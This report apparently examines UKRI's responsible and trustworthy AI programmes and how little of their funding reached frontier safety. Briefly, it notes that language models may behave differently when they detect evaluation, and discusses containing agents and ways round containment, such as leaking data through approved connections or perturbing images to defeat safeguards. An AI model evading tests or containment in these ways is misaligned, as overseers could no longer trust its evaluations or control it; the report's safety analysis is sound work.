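# UKRI's responsible and trustworthy AI programmes of 2023 and 2024, and how much of their money reached frontier safety

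## What UKRI is, and what counts as frontier safety

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom. It contains seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, together with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which funds companies. The two councils that matter most for AI are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds most of the country's academic AI research, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which funds work on AI in fields such as philosophy, law and the creative arts.

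Between 2020 and 2024 UKRI backed four AI programmes, worth about £160 million in total, that it presented wholly or partly as work on "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI. They were Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (£33 million), Responsible AI UK (£31 million, later £35 million), Bridging Responsible AI Divides, or BRAID (£15.9 million), and nine AI research hubs (£80 million). Over the same years the British government became worried that the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, might help people do serious harm or escape human control. Research on those dangers is called frontier safety. It is hard to tell from the programmes' titles how much of the £160 million paid for it.

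The sum is modest by UKRI's current standards. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) put UKRI's budget for 2026–27 at £9.2 billion, with AI research funding due to reach almost £400 million a year by 2030. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is still a priority in UKRI's 2026 AI strategy, so it is still worth asking what funding under that name pays for.

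### How UKRI awards money

UKRI mostly works through open calls. A council publishes a topic, a budget and a set of rules, universities send in proposals, and other researchers judge them. In ordinary peer review, specialists comment in writing on each proposal, and a panel then ranks the proposals. Calls for large awards often include a first round of short outlines, or an interview.

The competition for three hubs in the mathematics of AI shows how this narrows a field. EPSRC's *Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the successful outlines, which included bids on optimisation, probabilistic AI, information theory and "stable and trustworthy AI computation". The bids on probabilistic AI and information theory won hubs, but the "stable and trustworthy" bid did not. For Responsible AI UK, UKRI used an expert panel and then an interview, without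 written reviews, and judged bids mainly on quality and fit to the call.

Because of that second criterion, researchers propose projects that will score well against the wording of a call, which officials wrote months earlier. Some calls leave researchers more choice than others. In UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, the call for the three mathematics hubs, EPSRC set no research priorities beyond foundational problems in AI, so a team could have bid for a hub on the theory of frontier safety.

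A headline grant figure can mean either a project's full economic cost or the part of it that UKRI pays. The university works out the full cost when it applies. According to Research Councils UK guidance, this includes researchers' time, equipment and a share of the university's buildings, library, finance office and central computing. Under UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*, the council pays 80% of the total and the university finds the rest. The university's real share can be larger, because UKRI acknowledged in *Research financial sustainability* (2026) that universities sometimes ask for less than a project will cost, thinking a cheaper bid looks more competitive.

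The £80 million announced for the nine AI hubs matches EPSRC's own contribution, and their full cost would be about £100 million. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, the call for six of the hubs, gave a total of £75 million, of which EPSRC would pay £60 million, or 80%. The mathematics call offered up to £20 million more from EPSRC, also 80% of the full cost.

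The £31 million headline figure for Responsible AI UK is probably the programme's full cost, with about £6 million of it coming from universities. The UKRI call that created the programme, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offered up to £25 million to cover 80% of the full cost, which implies a total of £31.25 million. The University of Cambridge's listing of the same call, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), gave the total budget as £31.2 million. However, the call also allowed for another £5 million in the second year, which would have brought UKRI's own payment to £30 million, so the headline could instead refer to UKRI's payment alone.

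The ambiguity changes percentages a good deal. Responsible AI UK's three largest grants, its keystone projects, came to £10.5 million, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). The funding call, RAI UK's *Keystone Projects*, gave its £3.5 million ceiling at 80% of full cost. The keystones' share of the programme is 34% measured against £31 million and 42% measured against £25 million.

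### Two special pots

Two funds outside the councils' ordinary budgets paid for much of this work. The older is the Strategic Priorities Fund, which spread £831 million over 34 programmes on subjects as varied as clean air, modern slavery and chronic pain. It grew out of the Nurse Review of 2015, which found British research funding slow to respond to new problems, weak at supporting work across disciplines, and poorly coordinated with government. *Final Evaluation of the UKRI Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (Rosemberg, Brown and Yordanova, 2026) stresses that the money was "neutral", meaning it belonged to no single council or department. Councils told the evaluators that this made them less possessive about it. UKRI chose the programmes centrally and councils ran them, usually with a government department involved.

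Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was one of the 34. UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* page lists it at £34 million, £1 million more than the usual figure, and describes its purpose as research into how to design autonomous systems and check that they are safe, reliable and fit to deploy.

The Technology Missions Fund came later and had a more commercial purpose. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes a £250 million commitment through the fund to secure British leadership in critical technologies. The fund supported Responsible AI UK and grants to companies through an Innovate UK programme called BridgeAI. EPSRC funded the hubs, and AHRC funded BRAID.

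### The announcements of June 2023 and February 2024

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems started in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 a government white paper on AI regulation proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. A policy like that creates demand for research on AI in medicine, policing or finance, because regulators work by field.

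On 14 June 2023 the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, announced £54 million for AI research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The government also founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, that month. On 6 February 2024 ministers published their response to the white-paper consultation and announced "over £100 million" more.

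Bids for Responsible AI UK closed on 23 February 2023, and bids for the mathematics hubs closed on 8 June 2023. Both dates were months before the Bletchley summit, so there is little reason to expect the competitions' terms to reflect the summit's concerns.

| Announced | Item | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Responsible AI UK | £31m | Research on responsible AI |
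| June 2023 | 42 BridgeAI feasibility studies | £2m | Business tools for assessing AI |
| June 2023 | 13 net-zero grants | £13m | AI for energy, land use and carbon capture |
| June 2023 | Two Turing AI fellowships | £8m | Mathematics of machine learning; medical imaging |
| February 2024 | Nine research hubs | £80m | Developing AI and applying it |
| February 2024 | UK–US partnership | £9m | Responsible AI, and AI for science |
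| February 2024 | Support for regulators | £10m | Skills and practical tools |
| February 2024 | Ten BRAID scoping studies | £2m | Responsible AI in particular sectors |
| February 2024 | BRAID second phase | £7.6m | Larger projects, fellowships and training |
| February 2024 | 21 BridgeAI projects | £19m | Business adoption of trusted AI |

UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* divides the June money into £31 million for Responsible AI UK, £2 million for the BridgeAI studies, £13 million for net-zero projects and £8 million for fellowships. The first two total £33 million, or 61%, but ministers described the whole package as money for trustworthy and secure AI. The notes to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* list the thirteen net-zero "projects", which are thirteen university grants for what appear, from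 their titles, to be seven pieces of work, including breeding biofuel crops, running biogas plants and planning new woodland. This work may be worthwhile, but none of it is research on whether AI is trustworthy. The fellowships are harder to classify. Michael Bronstein's concerns the geometry of machine learning, with uses in drug and food design, while Alison Noble's, on medical imaging, includes some study of ethics and of how a system explains its decisions.

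Two official releases on the same day in February reached roughly £100 million by different sums. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* covers the hubs, the American partnership, the regulators and the BRAID scoping studies, which total £101 million. It also covers £19 million for BridgeAI, which would bring the total to £120 million. "Over £100 million" fits either total. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* leaves out the regulators and BridgeAI but adds £7.6 million for a second phase of BRAID, for a total of £98.6 million. Counting each item once, the two releases cover £127.6 million, and the hubs' £80 million is 63% of that.

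UKRI had also promised the BridgeAI money earlier. In June 2023 it said that £19 million, on top of the £54 million, would go to the feasibility studies that did well. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* describes the 21 winning projects, whose aims range from raising confidence in language models for customer service to improving safety in logistics.

The government's February release also includes a separate £100 million that is easy to confuse with the headline figure. The government invested this money in AISI, its own body outside the UKRI programmes, to evaluate the risks of new models, which was frontier safety work. A small frontier-safety share within UKRI's programmes could therefore reflect a division of labour between UKRI and AISI, and would not by itself show that the state neglected the subject.

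### What the four terms mean

Responsible AI, the broadest of the terms, means developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and make harm less likely. UKRI's 2023 call listed gaps in fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and safety, but left the winning team to define "responsible and trustworthy" as an early task. UKRI also wanted more businesses to adopt AI and more of the public to accept it. In a typical example of responsible AI research, Judy Robertson's BRAID study at the University of Edinburgh, she set out to work with young people on what generative AI could look like in secondary schools.

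Trustworthy AI is a narrower idea, concerned with whether people have good grounds to rely on a system. Gopal Ramchurn, who leads Responsible AI UK, said in The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop ‘trustworthy’ AI* that people tend to treat it as a technical matter of testing a system in well-defined settings. Much of the work is assurance, which means producing evidence and argument that a system meets stated requirements. For example, Christopher Burr's BRAID project at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and AI, aimed to turn an existing assurance platform into an open-source tool for people who build digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical object or process.

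Domain trustworthiness is whether people can rely on an AI system in one setting, such as a hospital, a court or a vehicle. PROBabLE Futures, a keystone project with a grant of nearly £3.5 million, studies the uncertainty in AI systems that police and courts use. A finding about how magistrates read a risk score may be important for justice but of no use to a hospital, because such findings depend largely on the setting.

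Frontier safety is research on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Those risks include dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon; misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend; and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop it. AISI's evaluations of new models are the clearest British example of this research. According to DSIT, the government defined frontier AI for the Bletchley summit as models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". By this definition the frontier moves, and the leading models of February 2024 are now far behind it. A project does not count as frontier safety merely because its researchers used a leading model at the time.

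DSIT drew a similar line in its own response, putting electoral interference, discrimination and intellectual property among the "key issues of today", and biosecurity and AI alignment among the risks "of tomorrow". The vocabulary still overlaps, so sorting by keyword doesn't work. The University of Southampton's *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (2023) linked the programme's work, a month after Bletchley, to the declaration's call for "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe". The research it described was on the technical, social, legal and ethical challenges of responsible AI, much as before.

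### Direct, transferable and other work

This report sorts the grants by the aims and possible uses of the research, not by the terms used to describe it. The three categories are the report's own, not UKRI's. Direct work is research whose stated aim is frontier safety. Transferable work has another aim, but its methods could be used on frontier models. Other work is research on ethics, regulation, domain trustworthiness or AI development with no clear use for frontier safety.

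Stated aims are a crude guide, since a team may do more or less than it proposed in its summary, but they are public and were written before anyone knew the results. Almost any result about machine learning could help with frontier safety somehow, so a project counts as transferable only if someone could run its method on a large general-purpose model and learn something about a severe risk. That bar is still low, so the total for direct and transferable work is a generous upper figure.

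A benchmark that tests medical chatbots on, say, a thousand patients' questions, with doctors marking each answer for dangerous advice, would not count as direct work. The researchers may well run it on the newest models from OpenAI or Google, and a bad answer could kill someone, but the harm in view is a clinical error affecting one patient at a time. Whether the benchmark is transferable depends on whether any of it is useful outside medicine. A fixed list of clinical questions is not, because a good score is little evidence of whether a model would help an attacker or evade oversight, so the benchmark belongs under other work. If the team also invented an automatic way of rewording questions until a model gives a dangerous answer, the project would be transferable, because that technique works just as well on questions about pathogens.

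A theorem about uncertainty in neural networks is harder to classify because it isn't tied to any setting. Conformal prediction, a well-known result, applies to any predictor, including neural networks. Suppose a network classifies photographs of skin and scores how badly each possible diagnosis fits the picture. Researchers run the network on 99 labelled photographs it has not seen before and record the score of the correct diagnosis each time. For a new photograph, they keep every diagnosis that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of those 99 scores. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set they keep contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%.

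That argument does not depend on the size or design of the network, so the method could run on a frontier model, and a model that flags its own doubtful answers is easier to supervise. The work therefore counts as transferable. It does not count as direct because the theorem's one assumption is that new cases resemble the test cases. Frontier safety researchers worry most about situations where this assumption fails, because an attacker picks the inputs or a model behaves well under test and differently afterwards. A theorem that holds only for infinitely wide networks would count as other work until someone used it to develop a method that runs on a real model.

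## Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, 2020 to 2024

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) was the oldest of the four programmes, and much of its work concerned machines that move. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022), a paper by researchers from across the programme, defines autonomous systems as ones that can act with little or no human supervision. Typical examples are driverless cars, drones and hospital robots. Companies already used such machines in controlled settings, but UKRI (2021) warned that they could behave unexpectedly around the public, which could cause harm and hold back their use across the country. It therefore wanted the programme to speed up adoption as well as improve safety.

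### A hub and six nodes

The idea for the programme came through EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative. A coordinating hub opened in September 2020 at the universities of Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London, directed by Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton. Its staff did their own research, trained people, and dealt with companies, regulators and the public. The programme's government partners included the Ministry of Defence and the Department for Transport, according to *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), a technical annex by Technopolis, the consultancy that evaluated the parent fund.

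UKRI had chosen six research projects, called nodes, by 5 November 2020, when the trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation reported on them in *New Trustworthy Autonomous Systems projects launched* (2020). The leads below come from UKRI's announcement. Most of the questions are simplified from ones that speakers on the six themes raised at a programme workshop in September 2021. The security question comes from the security node's final report, TAS-S (2024).

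| Node | Lead in 2020 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor, Bristol | How can anyone certify a system whose functions change after it enters service? |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy, Edinburgh | How can regulators check that a machine meets the real intent behind a rule? |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu, York | How should designers model human behaviour so that people and machines can cooperate? |
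| Security | Neeraj Suri, Lancaster | How can a system stay secure in surroundings that nobody controls? |
| Trust | Helen Hastie, Heriot-Watt | How should a robot adapt to a person whose needs change? |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi, Leicester | How can designers make a system easy to check against its requirements? |

UKRI funded six nodes, and the University of Southampton now gives six as well, but some sources give seven. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page that predates the awards, refers to seven nodes "to be awarded". In February 2021 UKRI opened a separate competition, worth up to £3 million, for up to four smaller projects on responsibility, including who is accountable when an autonomous system fails. The money for a seventh node may have gone to this competition, but UKRI did not say so.

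The usual cost of £33 million is probably rounded down, since the 2021 call gives £33.7 million and the Technopolis annex £33.9 million.

### Writing down what a machine should do

Before anyone can test whether a system is trustworthy, someone has to write a specification, which describes what the system is supposed to do. Abeywickrama and colleagues show how hard this is with Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in". Learner drivers pick up what counts as cutting in from an instructor over many lessons, but software needs something closer to a formula, with a gap in metres and a difference in speed. Another rule tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Turning that into a formula requires assuming something about what the other driver might do, and if the assumption is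 wrong, the car may not be safe.

Machine learning adds a further difficulty. Engineers conventionally fix a system's requirements, then design, build and test it before putting it into service. A drone that learns to land in gusty wind gets its behaviour from training, and that behaviour may keep changing afterwards. Abeywickrama and colleagues listed the main standards for airborne systems and found that none covered the learning-based controllers then in development. They also asked how to specify what a drone should do in conditions its training did not cover.

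A specification can also be complete and still describe a useless machine, such as a drone that avoids collisions by never taking off. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless car in a crowded market square, where the safest choice is to wait until the way is completely clear, which might take all day. A human driver would creep forward. People want more than safety from these machines, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists eight qualities drawn from a literature review, including reliability, security, usability and ethics.

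### A worked example

Suppose a neural network is flying a delivery drone towards a wall. The drone is *d* metres from the wall and approaching it at *v* metres per second.

The first step is to write a safety specification. As TAS-S explains, this must define the states in which the system may start and the states it must never reach. Here the drone starts in a hover 20 metres from the wall and must never come closer than 1 metre.

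The second step is verification, which means showing that the system meets the specification. It is very hard to prove anything useful about a large neural network directly. One common solution is to leave the network alone and put a simple safety controller beside it that can do only one thing, which is to brake. If the brakes slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second, it needs *v*²/8 metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time as long as

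*v*² ≤ 8(*d* − 1).

At 9 metres from the wall, the right-hand side is 64, so the drone may fly at up to 8 metres per second. The safety controller does not restrict the network below that limit. When the drone reaches the limit, the controller takes over and brakes.

The proof has three parts. First, the starting state satisfies the inequality, because 0 is less than 152. Second, no forbidden state satisfies it, because the right-hand side is negative when the drone is closer than 1 metre, and a square cannot be negative. Third, braking preserves the inequality, because *v*² and 8(*d* − 1) both fall at a rate of 8*v* as the drone approaches the wall, until it stops. A set of states with these three properties is called an inductive invariant. It covers every possible approach to the wall, whatever the network has learned, without anyone having to simulate each one.

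This kind of proof involves distances and speeds, so it needs real numbers as well as whole ones. This was an obstacle for the security node because the proof tool for TLA+, a language Amazon and Microsoft use to specify and check systems, could handle whole-number arithmetic automatically but not real arithmetic. Ovini Gunasekera, a doctoral researcher at Lancaster, and her colleagues extended the tool to handle both.

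The third step is monitoring, because the proof holds only if its assumptions do. If a tailwind cuts the braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, a drone doing 8 metres per second needs almost 11 metres to stop. It has 9, so it hits the wall at about 3 metres per second. An onboard monitor can compare the measured braking with the braking the proof assumed, and lower the speed limit when they differ. The monitor also needs some margin, because if it checks ten times a second, the drone travels 0.8 metres between checks.

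Specifications can leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to write down. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that was required never to hit a wall. Software that builds controllers automatically would report that no controller could meet this requirement, because the specification left out the assumption that walls stay still, and in the worst case a wall could move and hit the robot.

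The last step is the safety argument. Engineers claim that the drone will not hit buildings, break that claim into smaller ones, and attach evidence to each. The proof supports the claim about stopping, flight tests support the figure for the brakes, and sensor trials support the measurement of distance. Abeywickrama and colleagues want "continuous certification" while the system is in service, since a certificate issued beforehand is weak evidence about a machine that has changed since. The weak point is usually perception. If a camera mistakes a glass wall for open sky, the drone has the wrong value for *d*, and the proof can't guarantee that it will stop in time.

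### What the security node found

The security node did much of its work on perception. Among other dangers, it studied adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies them. Alvaro Lopez Pellicer, Plamen Angelov and Neeraj Suri at Lancaster built a defence called UNICAD, which compares each image with stored examples of known objects. If the image resembles none of them, UNICAD removes noise and compares again. If the image now matches, it was probably an attack. Otherwise, it probably shows a new kind of object.

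The team tested UNICAD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained it on nine categories and left out trucks to see whether it would detect that trucks were new. The figures below are for versions built on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

| Test | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with UNICAD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 97.6% | 92.9% |
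| PGD attack, small changes | 56.8% | 77.8% |
| PGD attack, large changes | 0.7% | 82.3% |
| C&W attack | 0.8% | 79.3% |
| Detecting the unseen category | 0% | 83.4% |

PGD changes a picture in steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, up to a fixed limit. C&W searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the picture. The gains are large, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by almost five percentage points, and the defended system still got about one attacked picture in five wrong, which would be far too many for an aircraft. These were also standard attacks, and someone who knew how UNICAD worked could design a picture to get past it.

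Other results were more modest. Yi Li, Angelov and Suri trained a system to repair attacked pictures, using one collection of ordinary photographs and another of attacked ones, and tested it on 10,000 images from a third. Its recovery score averaged 72.3% across clean pictures and seven kinds of attack, against 71.0% for the best existing method. Researchers at Cranfield University, the node's other home, built the physics of flight control into a model that infers the intent behind an unknown drone's flight. TAS-S reports a 48.28% improvement over traditional methods, but that figure does not show how often the model is right.

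The Cranfield team also built monitors like the one in the drone example. One estimates a vehicle's position from cameras and motion sensors and compares it with the satellite signal. If the two disagree, it treats the signal as fake and stops using it. The team tested this monitor on recorded driving data. Another scans the ground below a drone for places to land in an emergency, rejects any patch that is too steep or rough, and picks the nearest remaining one. It passed outdoor flight tests on a drone the team built for the purpose.

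By October 2024 the node had produced 62 publications and an AI security company called Mindgard, and had contributed to ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of autonomous vehicles. Its social scientists also surveyed the public and ran focus groups, and found that people distrusted autonomous vehicles because they feared hacking, malfunctions, too little testing and job losses.

### What the programme left behind

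The programme held its closing event in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024) lists 26 exhibits, including DAISY, a prototype robot to help assess patients in emergency departments; Kaspar, a robot that teaches autistic children about cause and effect; and a jazz quartet with three AI players. Judging by their descriptions, none was about severe risks from general-purpose models. Ramchurn called the event a window into "early results", and Michael Boniface, the hub's impact director, said the programme had shown how autonomous systems can improve lives. Claims made by organisers at a celebration are weak evidence of what the research achieved.

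The official evaluation, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the parent fund and TAS was not one of its eight case studies. The evaluators credit TAS with informing the Department for Transport's *Transport AI Action Plan* of 2025. Across the whole fund, they found good evidence that officials used the research, but no further evidence yet of wider benefits to society. Only five programmes had completed a final impact evaluation by April 2025, and the evaluators expected most effects to appear two or three years after a programme ended.

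The clearest link between TAS and Responsible AI UK is the people who worked on both. Ramchurn went on to run Responsible AI UK, and Prokar Dasgupta of King's College London, who led the health sessions at the showcase, worked on its later papers. The new programme also adopted TAS's practice of putting engineers, lawyers and social scientists on the same project, and built up European links. Its *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) mentions membership of a European framework for trustworthy AI.

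One of those links led to *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper by Responsible AI UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association, an industry and research body that continues the work of the French programme Confiance.ai. Aled Lloyd Owen, Gopal Ramchurn and colleagues based it on a review of past projects and a workshop in April 2025. They found that governments and companies now largely agree on principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, but often do not know how to put them into practice, above all in medicine and law. They thought TAS had shown the value of involving doctors and other users in a project from the start. They also wanted developers to keep checking AI systems after release, as drug companies do with medicines, and asked how to create a lasting international equivalent of the TAS hub. These are the views of experienced people,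 several of them from the programmes under review, and the paper does not measure whether projects run this way produced safer systems than others.

### Whether the methods work on language models

The joint paper expresses doubt that methods for bounded machines carry over easily to general-purpose models. Engineers assess older kinds of AI system within their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are supposed to work. For a driverless car, those might be dry motorways in daylight, which a test team can sample. People use language models for almost anything, so there is no comparable list of conditions to test. Responsible AI UK also points out that language models may change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, which undermines the evidence from any test.

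The specification is an even bigger problem, because a proof needs a precise set of forbidden states to rule out. "Closer than 1 metre" is exact, and the laws of motion determine how the drone gets there, but nobody has formally defined what counts as useful help to someone making a biological weapon. The same paragraph about growing bacteria might help a student pass an exam or an attacker get past a difficult step, depending on who reads it and what they already know.

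There is also a good argument for the other side, based on the same drone. The proof did not rely on the untrusted network behaving well, because a much simpler mechanism enforced a limit on it. Engineers can limit a language model agent in the same way, which is directly useful against loss of control. If a company lets a model write and run code on its servers, for example, a separate program can block every connection except those on an approved list. If that program works, the block holds however the model behaves.

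Containment also has limits. The drone could safely stop when it reached the boundary, but an agent can't take back an email it has already sent. A model might also leak secrets through an approved connection. Containment works best against harmful actions that software can recognise, and it does little about harmful advice.

Research on attacks carries over more easily. Many large models now accept images as well as text, and an attacker can search for changes to an image that defeat such a model's safeguards, much as PGD searches for changes that make a classifier misidentify an object. UNICAD was built on a general-purpose image model. It is not known whether its defence would work on a much larger system, but researchers could test this and learn from the result.

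On balance, the programme's methods for attacking and containing a model carry over reasonably well, but its methods for certifying one do not. The mathematical proofs carry over only in part, since they can cover the software around a model but not the model's output.

By the test set out earlier, none of TAS was direct work on frontier safety. UKRI set its themes in 2020, and they all concerned autonomous systems. Part of the programme was transferable, most clearly the security node's research on adversarial attacks, followed by the functionality and verifiability nodes' work on checking systems that change in use. The other three nodes, the responsibility projects and most of the hub's projects count as other work, because they dealt with particular kinds of machine, particular users, or the law and ethics around them.

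UKRI announced the £33 million as a single sum and did not say how much of it went to the transferable part. Counting all the funding for those three nodes would overstate that amount. The security node, for instance, also studied how much electronic stability control reduces car crashes and how to encrypt messages between swarms of microscopic devices.

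## Responsible AI UK and how its money was divided

Responsible AI UK began on 1 May 2023, also under Gopal Ramchurn at Southampton. It covers almost any use of AI, from music software to police work.

Responsible AI UK's aims go beyond research. The team promised a "toolkit" of technical methods, case studies, guidelines and policies for every main sector of the economy in the summary of the University of Southampton's grant, *AI UK*. It also promised to connect the country's existing AI networks, train people who build or use AI, and advise policymakers.

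Eight universities from all four UK nations run the programme. According to King's College London's *Responsible AI UK*, Southampton leads, and the others are Cambridge, Glasgow, Nottingham, Swansea, King's, University College London and Queen's University Belfast. Ramchurn's deputy is Gina Neff, who studies the social effects of technology at Cambridge. Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineer at the Open University, took charge of research in July 2025.

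### How the consortium gives out money

UKRI made one large award to the Responsible AI UK consortium, which then distributed much of the money through its own competitions. Researchers elsewhere applied to Southampton and its partners rather than to UKRI.

Responsible AI UK began by consulting people on what it should fund, through public meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff and 22 round-table discussions. *Vision to Reality* (2024), its first annual report, describes the three themes that emerged for the large keystone projects: AI in organisations and the economy, reducing AI's harms while keeping its benefits, and law and regulation across borders. The public meetings ended in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and the keystone competition opened four weeks after the summit. A team could have bid for a frontier safety project under the second theme, but the consortium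 did not request one under any of the three.

The rules for the international partnerships show how the smaller competitions worked. A panel scored each bid from 1 to 10, mainly on quality and fit. Fit included how closely a project matched the programme's own objectives (Responsible AI UK, 2023). The consortium's investigators could join a bid but not lead one, and winners had to keep their spending within 5% of their forecast. By the autumn of 2024 the consortium was funding 23 projects, about 6% of the more than 370 applications it had received across its research competitions.

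### From £31 million to £35 million

In May 2024, UKRI added £4 million to the budget from the Technology Missions Fund. This was probably the extra second-year funding that the original call had allowed for. UKRI said in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* that the money would support the keystone projects and pay for two "satellite" projects. The satellites cost £1.4 million in total. UKRI did not say how it would divide the other £2.6 million.

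| Stream | Awards | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 3 | £10.5m | Large projects by several universities |
| Impact accelerator | 7 | Up to £1.5m | Getting existing research into use |
| Satellite | 2 | £1.4m | Public views of AI (£750,000); productivity (£650,000) |
| International partnership | 11 | Up to £1m | Joint work with research centres abroad |
| Skills | 6 | About £500,000 | Courses and teaching materials |
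| Enterprise | 3 | Over £300,000 | Turning research into companies |
| Collaboration | 11 | Almost £200,000 | Travel and visits for short joint projects |
| Cornerstone | Apparently 5 | No figure given | Projects led by the programme's own early-career researchers |

The sums for impact accelerators and international partnerships are maximums from the original calls. UKRI offered £50,000 to £300,000 for each accelerator, and the consortium offered £20,000 to £100,000 for each partnership. The actual awards were probably close to these maximums, because the first four streams add up to £14.4 million and the consortium says it distributed £14.6 million in its first year.

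The published sums total about £15.4 million, and the three keystones account for 68% of that. Responsible AI UK puts its total spending on projects at "over £17 million", a figure it first gave in 2024 and repeated in January 2026. The cornerstone work probably accounts for some of the difference.

The consortium has not published a breakdown of the remaining £18 million or so of the £35 million. This money must cover the programme's own researchers and staff, its events and its policy work. It may also include the roughly £6 million that probably came from universities, in which case the unexplained part of UKRI's contribution is nearer £12 million. Either way, a large share of the £35 million paid for running a national network, which was one of the programme's stated purposes.

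The skills money went mostly to schools. According to the University of Southampton's *Funding to improve AI skills among schoolchildren and under-served communities* (2024), the six projects included picture books, resources for teachers and help for young refugees dealing with misinformation. Judy Robertson's team at Edinburgh later posted a handbook on AI to every secondary school in Scotland.

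### Sorting the 28 research projects

Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 28 research projects, including 23 from the first year and five newer ones, which seem to be the cornerstones. The list leaves out the skills, enterprise and collaboration awards. None of the projects has frontier safety as its stated aim, so none counts as direct work.

| Sector | Projects | Transferable | Other | Unsorted |
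|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and creative industries | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defence and security | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Education | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance, regulation and policy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Health and wellbeing | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Science, innovation and technology | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Transport | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No sector given | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **28** | **3** | **22** | **3** |

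Most of the 22 projects in the "other work" category clearly belong there. MusicRAI looked for ways to generate music with small models and small collections of recordings, because large systems favour Western styles. AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS) drew up 12 principles for police use of AI. Another team filmed how passers-by in Britain and Sweden behave around delivery robots and driverless shuttles. A fourth adapted software for classifying election spending so that regulators in other countries could use it. These are reasonable things to study, but none would show whether a powerful model can help build a weapon or escape control.

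The three transferable projects are DOMINOS and two of the keystones, AdSoLve and PHAWM. AdSoLve tests language models for medicine and law, and PHAWM is developing tools that let people without technical training audit AI systems. DOMINOS appears to have been an international partnership, which would have limited its funding to £100,000, compared with about £7 million for the two keystones.

Several of the others were borderline. CulturAI studies how to write prompts so that a model's answers respect different cultures. Researchers can run that work on the newest models, but it deals with offence and exclusion rather than severe risks. AEGIS helped write a technical standard for AI that imitates empathy and is now working on a second one for general-purpose chatbots used as companions. A chatbot that is good at winning people's trust could also manipulate them, which worries some frontier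 safety researchers. AEGIS still counts as other work because it produced recommended practices for developers rather than a way to measure how manipulative a model is.

The three unsorted projects are REACT, TRAIS and one on "off-grid AI deployments". The annual report gives only their names, which is not enough information to sort them. All three appear to be cornerstones, so sorting them is unlikely to change the division of money much.

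Outside the 28 awards, Lars Kunze of the University of the West of England won an enterprise fellowship for PACER, software that studies the logs of autonomous systems to explain accidents and predict new ones. Responsible AI UK compares the recorders that supply those logs to the black boxes on aircraft. Companies could examine the logs of language model agents in a similar way, so PACER is plausibly transferable. The Responsible AI UK (2024) call limited each fellowship to £100,000.

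### DOMINOS: when a machine's rules conflict

Radu Calinescu of York, who led the resilience node in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, also led DOMINOS. It concerns the legal, ethical and social rules that people want a machine to follow. Rules that are each sensible can still clash in a situation that nobody foresaw.

Suppose a robot helps an elderly man at home. One rule tells it to phone for help within 2 minutes if he falls. Another tells it to make no calls for 60 minutes after he asks for quiet. Let *p* be the time in minutes when he asks for quiet, *f* the time when he falls, and *c* the time of the call. The first rule requires

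*f* ≤ *c* ≤ *f* + 2,

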